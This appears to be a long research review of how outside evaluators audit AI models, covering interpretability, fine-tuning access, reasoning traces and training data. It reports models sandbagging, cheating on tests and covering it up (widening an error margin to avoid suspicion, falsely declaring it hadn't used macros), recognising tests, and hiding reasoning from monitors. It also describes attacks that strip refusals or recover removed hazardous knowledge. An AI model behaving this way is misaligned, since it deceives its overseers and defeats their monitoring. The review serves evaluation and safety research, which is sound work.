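Asking the model worked best when it answered truthfully and backfired when it didn't. In the other two cases, the best gradient method added about four or five points, because gradients measure how much each fact affects the decision. The logit lens mostly showed which facts were in the prompt, and the sparse autoencoder revealed almost nothing about which ones mattered. An auditor worried about political pandering would have the same trouble.

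A tool may also look useless in these tests because the test models are damaged. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the Pando models they sampled had lost some chat ability and reasoned in visibly unnatural ways. They retrained 80 Pando models with a method that disturbs the original model less, and the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 models from another collection, the correlation between general knowledge and the logit lens's success was 0.76. Wang and colleagues also found leakage in some models trained on invented documents, which had traces of the planted topic in their activations even on unrelated text.

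*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined odd behavior that no one had planted. An AI agent searched ordinary transcripts for examples, such as a coding mistake, and then edited the prompt to see what made the behavior more or less common. This produced thousands of questions with measured answers, such as whether renaming a misleading parameter makes the mistake disappear. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than AuditBench's investigator, had to predict the answers from the transcript. In some setups, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

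None of the tools made the predictor more accurate. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, so a weak predictor is not the whole explanation. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between them. A hidden plan might leave a clearer trace than a coding slip, but most of the behaviors were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that failure on these is not encouraging for harder cases.

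One good result does support examining activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. With a natural language autoencoder and ordinary chat, the investigator could discover this motive without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the investigator found, but it helped connect them to a common cause. The output of a version trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring system, and an evaluator of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. Because the experiment tested one planted motive in one model, it shows that the tool can work, but not how often.

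### Internal features in real assessments

In 2026 Anthropic used these tools on models it was preparing to release. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Judging by the transcript alone, it could have been deliberately lying about what the tool had returned. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then fell back on that answer. The texts referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer, also indicated that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

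The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, describes several more cases, mostly from early versions of the model. In one, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it, but widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so Anthropic judged that the leak was probably an accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model's written reasoning already showed the cover-up, so the activations mainly added evidence that the model had first seen the answer by accident.

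In another case, the model was told not to use macros but used them anyway, then added an unused line of code declaring that it hadn't. The readout of its activations described an attempt to fool a grader, although the model had written nothing about one. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

That test matters because evaluators can't reliably predict a feature's effect from its name. When Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it shouldn't have had, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Moderately strengthening that feature made the model more likely to stop and refuse.

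Karvonen and colleagues apply the same caution to system cards in general. One claim in these cards is that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass was wrong. They recommend treating causal claims based on tools that examine model internals as suggestive. They also note that most case studies don't compare their findings with those of someone who read only the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the internals added.

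The most useful internal evidence so far may be about whether models recognize tests. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognized a test, usually without mentioning it. In a sample of real coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. Anthropic then used steering to suppress this recognition in an early version of the model. Misbehavior rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The ordinary audits had probably understated the model's misbehavior a little, and steering gave a rough estimate of how much.

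In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's reviewers used readings of the model's internals to connect its recognition of a test to a choice it made. That was up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic told readers less about the effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how recognizing a test changed the model's behavior. Readers have good reason to trust the audits less, but they can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse in real use.

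## What does the right to fine-tune a model add?

A low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model can't do the task, that it refuses, or that it is sandbagging. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero, because of refusals, on a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. Human experts score about 20%. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the model to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and it beat the experts.

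A helpful-only version solves that problem, but not sandbagging, because a sandbagging model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Fine-tuning on correct examples can help to separate sandbagging from inability. Each training step changes the weights $\theta$ slightly to reduce

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is the $t$-th piece of the correct answer, so the correct answer becomes more likely. In the multiplication example, training that raised the logit of the right answer, 408, from 2 to 4 would lift its probability from 27% to 73%.

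The fewer examples an evaluator uses to fine-tune a model, the stronger the evidence that a gain on new multiplication problems comes from an ability the model already had. One worked example contains far too little information to teach multiplication, but thousands might contain enough.

### The sandbagging games

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a blind test of this reasoning in December 2025. In the main game, a small team of evaluators received five models and their scores on tests of reasoning, programming, hacking puzzles, hard science questions and tic-tac-toe. Other researchers had trained two of the models to underperform and could restore both to full performance.

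At first the evaluators could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for deception. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

Prompting misled the team, who tried sixteen sets of standing instructions, including Bible verses, and treated a surprising rise in the score as a sign of hidden ability. Harmless models also improved after irrelevant prompts, sometimes by more than Cedar did. The probes did flag Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

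The same evaluators then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. For each test they tried, they took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a problem, trained the model under evaluation on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored best. This time, they classified two models correctly. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that they assigned to each model.

| Model | What it really was | Without training access | With training access |
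|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed broadly | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking puzzles only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The team's number of correct verdicts rose from one to two because it corrected two wrong verdicts and changed one right verdict to a wrong one. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, improved from 0.63 to 0.45. That is a big gain, but answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25. The team's overconfidence probably made both Brier scores worse.

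Evaluators can have access but too little time to use it well, as happened with Oak. The team suspected Oak after a prompt raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 8 points, but didn't have time to set up training on the puzzles. They trained it on two other tests instead, saw no improvement on the puzzles, and lowered their estimate. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved puzzle and its score rose by about 35 points. The researchers also think that training Yew, which the team never got to, would probably have reduced the suspicion of it.

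Training Cedar on a science question from another test raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. But an evaluator can't count on questions from other tests to reveal a hidden skill, because a model that hides only one skill may look normal until somebody trains it on that skill.

Training on one example restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. A small model that the team knew to be harmless gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the example showed how to beat it. Keeping the best-scoring version also inflates the gains a little, since some versions score well by luck.

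The size of a model's gain from fine-tuning doesn't reliably show how much it had been underperforming. Oak's score rose by 35 points, but it had been underperforming by only 13.

Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for a test of dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator can report the higher score without knowing why the first one was low, though the higher score may include ability that the training added. Someone who wants to know whether the model was misleading its testers still needs to detect sandbagging.

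The study had only one group of evaluators and ten models. Five of the models were in an easier practice game, where the evaluators caught one of the two sandbaggers using only transcripts and prompts, and raised no false alarms. The tests all had clear right answers. The underperformance was also artificial, and simple training may undo it more easily than it would undo sandbagging that serves some goal. A model with such a goal might do well whenever it recognized that it was being trained and continue to underperform elsewhere.

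### When there is no correct example

Evaluators can't always write good demonstrations to train a model on. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability from one that holds back on safety work, such as looking for security flaws. An overseer usually has no answer key for safety work and must judge it. An evaluator who doesn't know what flaws a program contains can't train the model on a complete list of them.

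Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations because it rewards good answers after the model produces them, but the model has to produce a good answer at least occasionally. If it does so once in 10,000 tries, a trainer who samples 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. A model that underperformed consistently enough could leave the trainer with no good answers to reward.

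Training a model not to refuse is easier, but it failed in the sandbagging games. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most tests got worse. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Hofstätter and colleagues, had more success with this method. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier training examples were often much more similar to the tests. They also report that Hofstätter's team brought out hidden abilities by fine-tuning, while steering failed on the models the team had built to be more resistant.

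### Knowledge that developers try to remove

Some developers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. An evaluator then needs to know whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a small Llama model, and saved versions at different stages to produce 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changes the model's weights or activations.

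The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After the most successful removal method, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the removal had worked. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

Fine-tuning for sixteen steps on at most 128 examples undid every method that left the model otherwise usable. A single step brought back more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The one method that mostly withstood fine-tuning had left its models barely fluent.

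The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK institute also contributed a prompt attack that most of the researchers hadn't seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models. These results are strong evidence that prompting alone can miss knowledge a model still has. However, all the models were derived from one small Llama model, and larger ones may behave differently.

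Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that usually takes much more fine-tuning to undo. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK institute examined this approach in protein models. Filtering reduced the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily last after fine-tuning.

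*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that combines many of these attacks, measures a model's general ability as well as its harmfulness after each attack, because a tampered model is dangerous only if it remains capable.

### Building the worst version on purpose

To estimate the worst that others could do with gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser, and trained another version on 264 hacking challenges.

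The biology scores rose substantially. Most of the gain came from stopping the model from refusing and from giving it a browser, so an evaluator with a helpful-only version and a good browsing tool might have measured much of that gain without the right to fine-tune. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

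The training made little difference on hacking tasks. The original model had never refused them, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. In simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it got hints.

The biology version did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" would mean giving novices meaningful help with making a known threat. A better-equipped attacker might have raised the model's capabilities further, since the training sets were fairly small and the software around the model was simple.

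METR (2025) reviewed this work without training the model itself, and OpenAI approved the text of the review before publication. METR asked OpenAI to show whether the model failed tasks because it refused or because it was unable to do them. It also asked OpenAI to train on biology data closer to the laboratory-procedure test, which mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI added such data and published results for a version that it had trained only to stop refusing. It adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the seven about bringing out the model's abilities. Outsiders can therefore improve a developer's fine-tuning without the right to do their own, but they depend on the developer to run the experiment.

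The verdict on gpt-oss is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026, which give an attacker a much better starting point. Amazon's open model Ergo scored 65% on software tasks that the company keeps out of training (Amazon, 2026), compared with 55% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Claude Opus 4.8, both closed models of the previous generation.

### Changing what a model believes about a test

Fine-tuning can also help evaluators find out what a model would do if it thought nobody was watching. They can write in the prompt that monitoring is off, but a suspicious model may treat this as a trap. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, trained models on invented documents that made such a notice believable, for example by describing an IT system that posts it automatically. They compared how often a model misbehaved with the notice and without it:

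$$G=P(\text{misbehaves}\mid\text{notice})-P(\text{misbehaves}\mid\text{no notice})$$

If $G$ grows after the training, the model was probably holding back because it suspected a test. Subtracting the second rate also removes the effect of any general tendency to behave worse after fine-tuning.

None of the 13 open models the researchers examined showed signs of hiding a goal in this way, so they created the problem by prompting two models to pursue a secret goal only when confident that no one would find out. In one test, the model sold gym subscriptions and could hide a harsh cancellation policy from a customer. With the notice, it hid the policy in 11% of conversations before the training and 90% after. Without the notice, the rate rose from 3% to 14%, so the gap $G$ grew from 8 to 76 points. Across all the experiments, $G$ grew by 24 to 68 points.

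A third model is better evidence because its bad tendency was in its weights. Redwood Research had trained it to seek reward. The rate at which it hid the policy rose from 9% to 33% with the notice, but stayed below 1% without it. The same procedure found nothing in the ordinary version of that model, which suggests that the documents didn't simply teach misbehavior.

The method has problems, though. In one set of programming tasks, cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32%. The training also damaged the models' reasoning until Haroen and colleagues added a step to protect it. They typically revised each set of documents about three times after reading the models' reasoning. If $G$ doesn't grow, the model may be harmless or may not have believed the documents. A large increase is worth taking seriously. Evaluators can detect one without seeing any activations, so Haroen and colleagues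 urge developers to let independent evaluators use the method.

### Uploading examples or controlling the weights

The right to fine-tune can mean access through a restricted interface or full control of the weights. With a restricted interface, the evaluator uploads examples, the developer's system trains on them, and the evaluator can then query the changed model. An evaluator with full control of the weights can choose the training method, reward whatever behavior the test requires, save versions during training, and inspect each version's activations.

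Evaluators can do a lot through a restricted fine-tuning interface. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed model. The method from the sandbagging games should also work through an interface, if the evaluator can choose how long to train and compare the resulting versions. But an interface that screens out harmful examples could block the training needed to test for dangerous capabilities.

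The choice of training method can matter too. In the experiments on removed knowledge, one attack changed all the weights and another trained a small add-on called a LoRA. Their success varied from model to model, and the result of 64 out of 65 counts the better attack each time. An evaluator whose interface offered only one of them would sometimes have underestimated what the model still knew. OpenAI's worst-case training was more elaborate, with reinforcement learning in which the model could use a browser or a computer terminal. None of these studies compared similar evaluators with full control to those with a good interface on the same models, so nobody has measured how much full control adds.

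### Is the fine-tuned model the right one to test?

One can fairly object to using a fine-tuned model's score to estimate everyday misuse, because the developer doesn't plan to release that version. If customers can only type questions into a closed product, it may not matter much what a team with a million-dollar budget could turn the model into. In the experiment on removed biology knowledge, the best prompt attack scored 28% and the best tampering attack scored 66%. A customer without access to the weights may never get close to 66%.

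The objection doesn't apply to a model with public weights, because anyone can build the modified version and the developer can't take the weights back. The fine-tuned model is also the right one to test if someone might steal the weights, or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The evaluator should still match the training to what the likely attacker could do. A hobbyist could run sixteen training steps on a small model, but couldn't have carried out OpenAI's procedure.

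When testing for sandbagging, the evaluator fine-tunes the model to learn about the released version. If training on one example restores an ability, the unmodified model probably has it too and might use it outside the test. This reasoning works only if the training is light, as the tic-tac-toe result shows. Measuring what a model is inclined to do requires even more care, because training can change that inclination. Haroen and colleagues ran control experiments to check for such a change but still can't fully rule it out.

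Fine-tuning can also give a cautious estimate of how dangerous a closed model is, because someone may later find a prompt that works better than any the evaluator tried. If the evaluator reports scores with and without fine-tuning, readers can see how much of the danger depends on access to the weights.

Even for public weights, estimating how much danger a release adds requires comparing the worst-case score with what existing open models can do. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. But they warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

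## What do reasoning traces and training data add?

A reasoning trace can show that a model scored low because it held back, or high because it cheated. In August 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, and OpenAI let METR read the model's raw traces. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the traces caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

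The traces also showed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. In passages quoted in the blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive*, METR reports that the model reasoned about the test and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. In one run it correctly identified METR's test environment, though in others it named the wrong test or the wrong organization. An evaluator who reads only outputs can easily miss this reasoning. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an account of an experiment in which testers planted fake labels in GPT-5's tasks. The model refused more often when a label suggested a test of dangerous hacking skills, but its final output rarely mentioned the label.

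METR argued that GPT-5 was safe because it lacked the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, an argument that depended on the model's low scores being accurate. The reasoning traces supported the scores, and so did OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about how it had developed the model. METR had taken no rigorous precautions against sandbagging, but thought GPT-5 would have needed an unlikely jump in ability to fake its results without getting caught. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, who called the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. She credited both increased access and better methods, but nobody has separated their effects.

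METR couldn't easily interpret some of the traces and didn't know whether their odd passages contained important reasoning. Readers of its report can't judge for themselves, because METR redacted some of the longer extracts. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that no redaction affected the conclusions.

### Traces help most when the actions look innocent

Evaluators can often catch cheating from a model's actions. In November 2025, METR ran an AI monitor over 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at software and research tasks. The monitor flagged 27, and people confirmed cheating in 14 of them. METR counted these 14 as failures, which cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR had not analyzed reasoning traces across its main runs, so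 the monitor probably caught most of this cheating from the model's actions.

METR (2026) had access to raw reasoning traces when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if the cheats counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. Finding the cheating stopped METR from reporting a misleading figure, although it didn't produce an accurate one.

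Sandbagging is harder to see in actions, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. METR looked for it in 81 Codex-Max transcripts with visible traces. It read 30 by hand and ran a monitor over the other 51, which raised seven alarms, all false. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial sandbagging examples. If it does as well on real ones, finding none in 51 transcripts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sandbagging rate as high as about 7%. METR called the sample very limited.

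OpenAI found a similar advantage more broadly. Across 13 evaluations, monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring only its outputs.

### How a readable trace can mislead

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a trace can misrepresent a model's reasoning. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor thinks 17 × 24 is 398. The model may settle on 398 at once and then write a plausible calculation that leads there. Or it may need to write out some text to get the answer, even though the text doesn't describe the computation. It could also hide information in its choice of words, which is called steganography.

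Evaluators need a different test for each problem:

- To catch an invented justification, they add a hint like the professor's. If the answer changes, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.
- To find out whether the written steps matter, they alter a step and see whether the answer changes.
- To look for hidden information, they reword the trace without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

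The last two tests require evaluators to edit a trace and have the model continue from it, so permission to read traces is not enough. Even reading access may be incomplete. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's public interface provides only summaries of its models' reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

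An imperfect reasoning trace can still be useful. METR gave models clues to questions they otherwise couldn't answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for a monitor to detect that use. This is encouraging for detecting complicated plans, which should also need written reasoning. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that even in grade-school mathematics, with no monitor and no incentive for concealment, correct answers often came with invalid derivations, especially on harder problems.

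An evaluator may be able to use a reasoning trace to predict a model's behavior without knowing how the model computed its answer, and the reverse can also happen. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of both. In one task, a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, although seven methods failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In another, models judged whether code had a security flaw. Probes found signs of the relevant reasoning in the models' activations, but a monitor did no better than always giving the most common verdict.

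Knowing that a model recognized a test also doesn't show how this affected its behavior. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of runs across 24 environments, about half the rate of its predecessor o3. Apollo first took a correlation in the traces as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved well because it recognized the tests, but later withdrew that interpretation.

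### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Many of the reassuring results came from models that were bad at hiding their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra is better at hiding its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and can do much more without writing its reasoning down.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mathematics problem, in human time, solved half the time with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
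| Obeyed an instruction about how to write its trace (UK institute's test) | 48% | 93% |
| The same in OpenAI's test, for traces of 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor caught from traces, when the prompt told the model to evade it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The UK institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure. The institute had little time, did not test Astra on long tasks with tools, and made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall.

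OpenAI also told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that saw only the traces caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt merely mentioned such a monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack. Seeing the actions helped much less with detecting sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

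An evaluator learns much less from a clean trace when the model has been told to hide its sandbagging. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is sandbagging, and the monitor raises no false alarms. If the monitor catches 79% of cases, one clean trace lowers that chance to 2.3%. If it catches 11%, the chance only falls to 9%. The 11% figure comes from a model told to hide, so it probably understates how much traces reveal in ordinary use. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, telling Astra about the monitor without asking it to hide made little difference.

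Astra's ability to hide has limits. When OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that required long written reasoning, a monitor that saw both its traces and its actions always detected the mathematics. OpenAI infers that the danger may be mostly confined to tasks that need little written reasoning. The blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that a model could write only the innocent parts of a harmful plan in its trace, as a revolutionary might write train times in a notebook that the police will read. The mathematics test doesn't answer this good objection, because the monitor was looking for any irrelevant mathematics.

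Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models but still found its traces legible and informative.

### Why the cause matters

Training can teach a model to hide its reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarizes earlier work which found that if developers penalize bad intentions in the trace, the model may keep cheating while writing innocent-looking reasoning. Models trained only on documents describing a monitor also learned to leave their misbehavior out of the trace. METR saw Sol's open cheating as partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's decision not to train against the traces was working. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since it might have learned to hide them.

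Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributes Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence, not to pressure on its traces or a change in design. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the decline is too large for that explanation. One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design that runs activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. The post reports that OpenAI uses only a little of it and considers the effect minimal. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the design, and they want qualified outsiders to get architecture details as well as raw traces.

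To settle this dispute, evaluators would need to know what data went into Astra and what its training rewarded, because reading more traces can't settle it. For Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR relied on that statement without verifying it.

### What evaluators could do with training data

**Checking for leaked test questions.** If the training data contains a test's questions or answers, a high score may reflect memorization. Suppose a model would get half the questions on a 100-question test right unaided but has memorized the answers to 30 of them. It will score about 65. An evaluator who can search the training data can remove those 30 and score the model on the other 70. Exact matching misses translations and close paraphrases, so the search also has to look for similar text.

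Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different historical flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI suspected that such recall had inflated the score, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol on that version. Outside evaluators who know the cutoff date can also write new questions, which partly solves the problem without access to the training data. A search of the training data would have helped with the UK institute's result of 30.9 minutes, because the published score doesn't show how much of the gain comes from memory.

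**Verifying that a developer removed hazardous material.** Evaluators can run the developer's filter on several hundred documents already known to be hazardous, count how many get through, and then search the filtered data for the same topics. This works better than reading a random sample, because if one document in a million is hazardous, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one. Even if the data set is clean, the model may still have the hazardous ability, because it may have worked out the missing knowledge from harmless sources. Fine-tuning tests for the ability more directly, but the fine-tuning experiments on removed knowledge didn't measure how much access to the data would add.

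**Finding out what training rewarded.** Suppose a programming task gives one point to any program that passes its tests. In 100 attempts, five hard-code the expected answers and all five pass. The other 95 try to solve the problem, and 19 pass. The average reward is 0.24. A simple form of reinforcement learning strengthens each passing attempt by 0.76 and weakens each failing one by 0.24. The total push is

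$$5\times 0.76=+3.8$$

for cheating and

$$19\times 0.76-76\times 0.24=-3.8$$

for honest work. Training therefore favors cheating, even though most of the passing programs were honest. Evaluators with the task, the scoring program and a sample of scored attempts could find this mistake. With only the finished model, they might see it cheat without knowing why.

Training records also help evaluators interpret good behavior, because a model trained on something close to a test may pass it and still behave badly elsewhere. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. None of the METR evaluations described here compares judgments made with and without such records, so they can't show how many errors the records would prevent.

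Access to training data could help evaluators narrow the search for a hidden behavior. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box auditors failed unless they knew whose interests a model secretly served, and rarely succeeded even then. An AI monitor could find planted examples in the training data, though less precisely when they were rarer. Lamerton and Roger didn't give those examples to the auditors, so it is unknown how much they would have helped.

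In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the team with neither did not. This is encouraging, but four teams is a very small sample, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the training data from that of the weights.

### More data than anyone can read

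Access to the training data is of little use if evaluators only receive the files. At 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need more than 300,000 years to read ten trillion words. Evaluators need tools that search by meaning as well as by exact words, and enough computing power to have AI models read large samples. They also need help from staff who know which files went into the final model, how often training repeated them and what the filters removed. Without that help, they might spend a week on a data set that the developer had abandoned.

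Search tools can find dangerous training text only if it looks dangerous. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a model that liked owls write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy came to like owls too, though the lists never mentioned owls. The researchers called this "subliminal learning" and got similar results with harmful tendencies. The effect generally required both models to start from the same or a very similar base, but developers often train new models on text from older ones. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in such text should also ask which model wrote it and test that model.

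### Can the weights stand in for the data?

Fine-tuning leaves traces inside a model. In 2025, Minder and colleagues ran unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic, and compared the activations:

$$\delta=\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}}$$

The difference $\delta$ often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning data, even when computed on the first few words of random text. Using $\delta$ as a steering vector made the model produce text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An evaluator with both sets of weights could use this method to guess what a developer had trained a model on without seeing the documents.

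The method works best on the artificial models that researchers build for auditing experiments. The signal weakened when the fine-tuning data included ordinary text, as it probably would for a commercial model. An evaluator who has only the finished version can't do the subtraction.

Evaluators can use a model's weights to identify topics to look for in the training data, but weights are a poor way to prove that something was absent from it. A model may contain little information about a virus because the developer removed the relevant papers, or because the model learned little from papers that are still there. The weights also can't reliably show whether the developer penalized suspicious reasoning or the model produced little of it to begin with. Evaluators need the training records to answer either question.

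## What do private documents and staff interviews add?

A developer's staff know things that an outsider can't learn by testing the model, such as what they rewarded in training and how much they rely on the model in their own work. METR has been asking staff about such things since 2025. In October 2025 it published a review of a single Anthropic report, and a year later it was finishing eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Throughout, it judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low. But the private material revealed a wrong answer about training, a miscounted survey and a public statement more reassuring than its private version.

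| Published | Subject | Main private material | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, a checklist, calls with staff | Risk low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, an internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, internal measurements, examples of the model's mistakes | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
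| May 2026 | Rogue deployments at four companies | Internal models with raw reasoning traces, details of use and monitoring | Small ones plausible, highly robust ones not |
| November 2026 | Faster AI research at Anthropic | Training metrics, scores of unreleased models, about fifteen interviews | Risk low, but early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

The models and the questions both changed between reviews, so the most useful evidence is METR's records of particular documents or answers that changed its mind.

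### The assurance checklist

The main claims in Anthropic's 2025 report were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked these claims. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, a critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision about the model's autonomy. It also let METR ask Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

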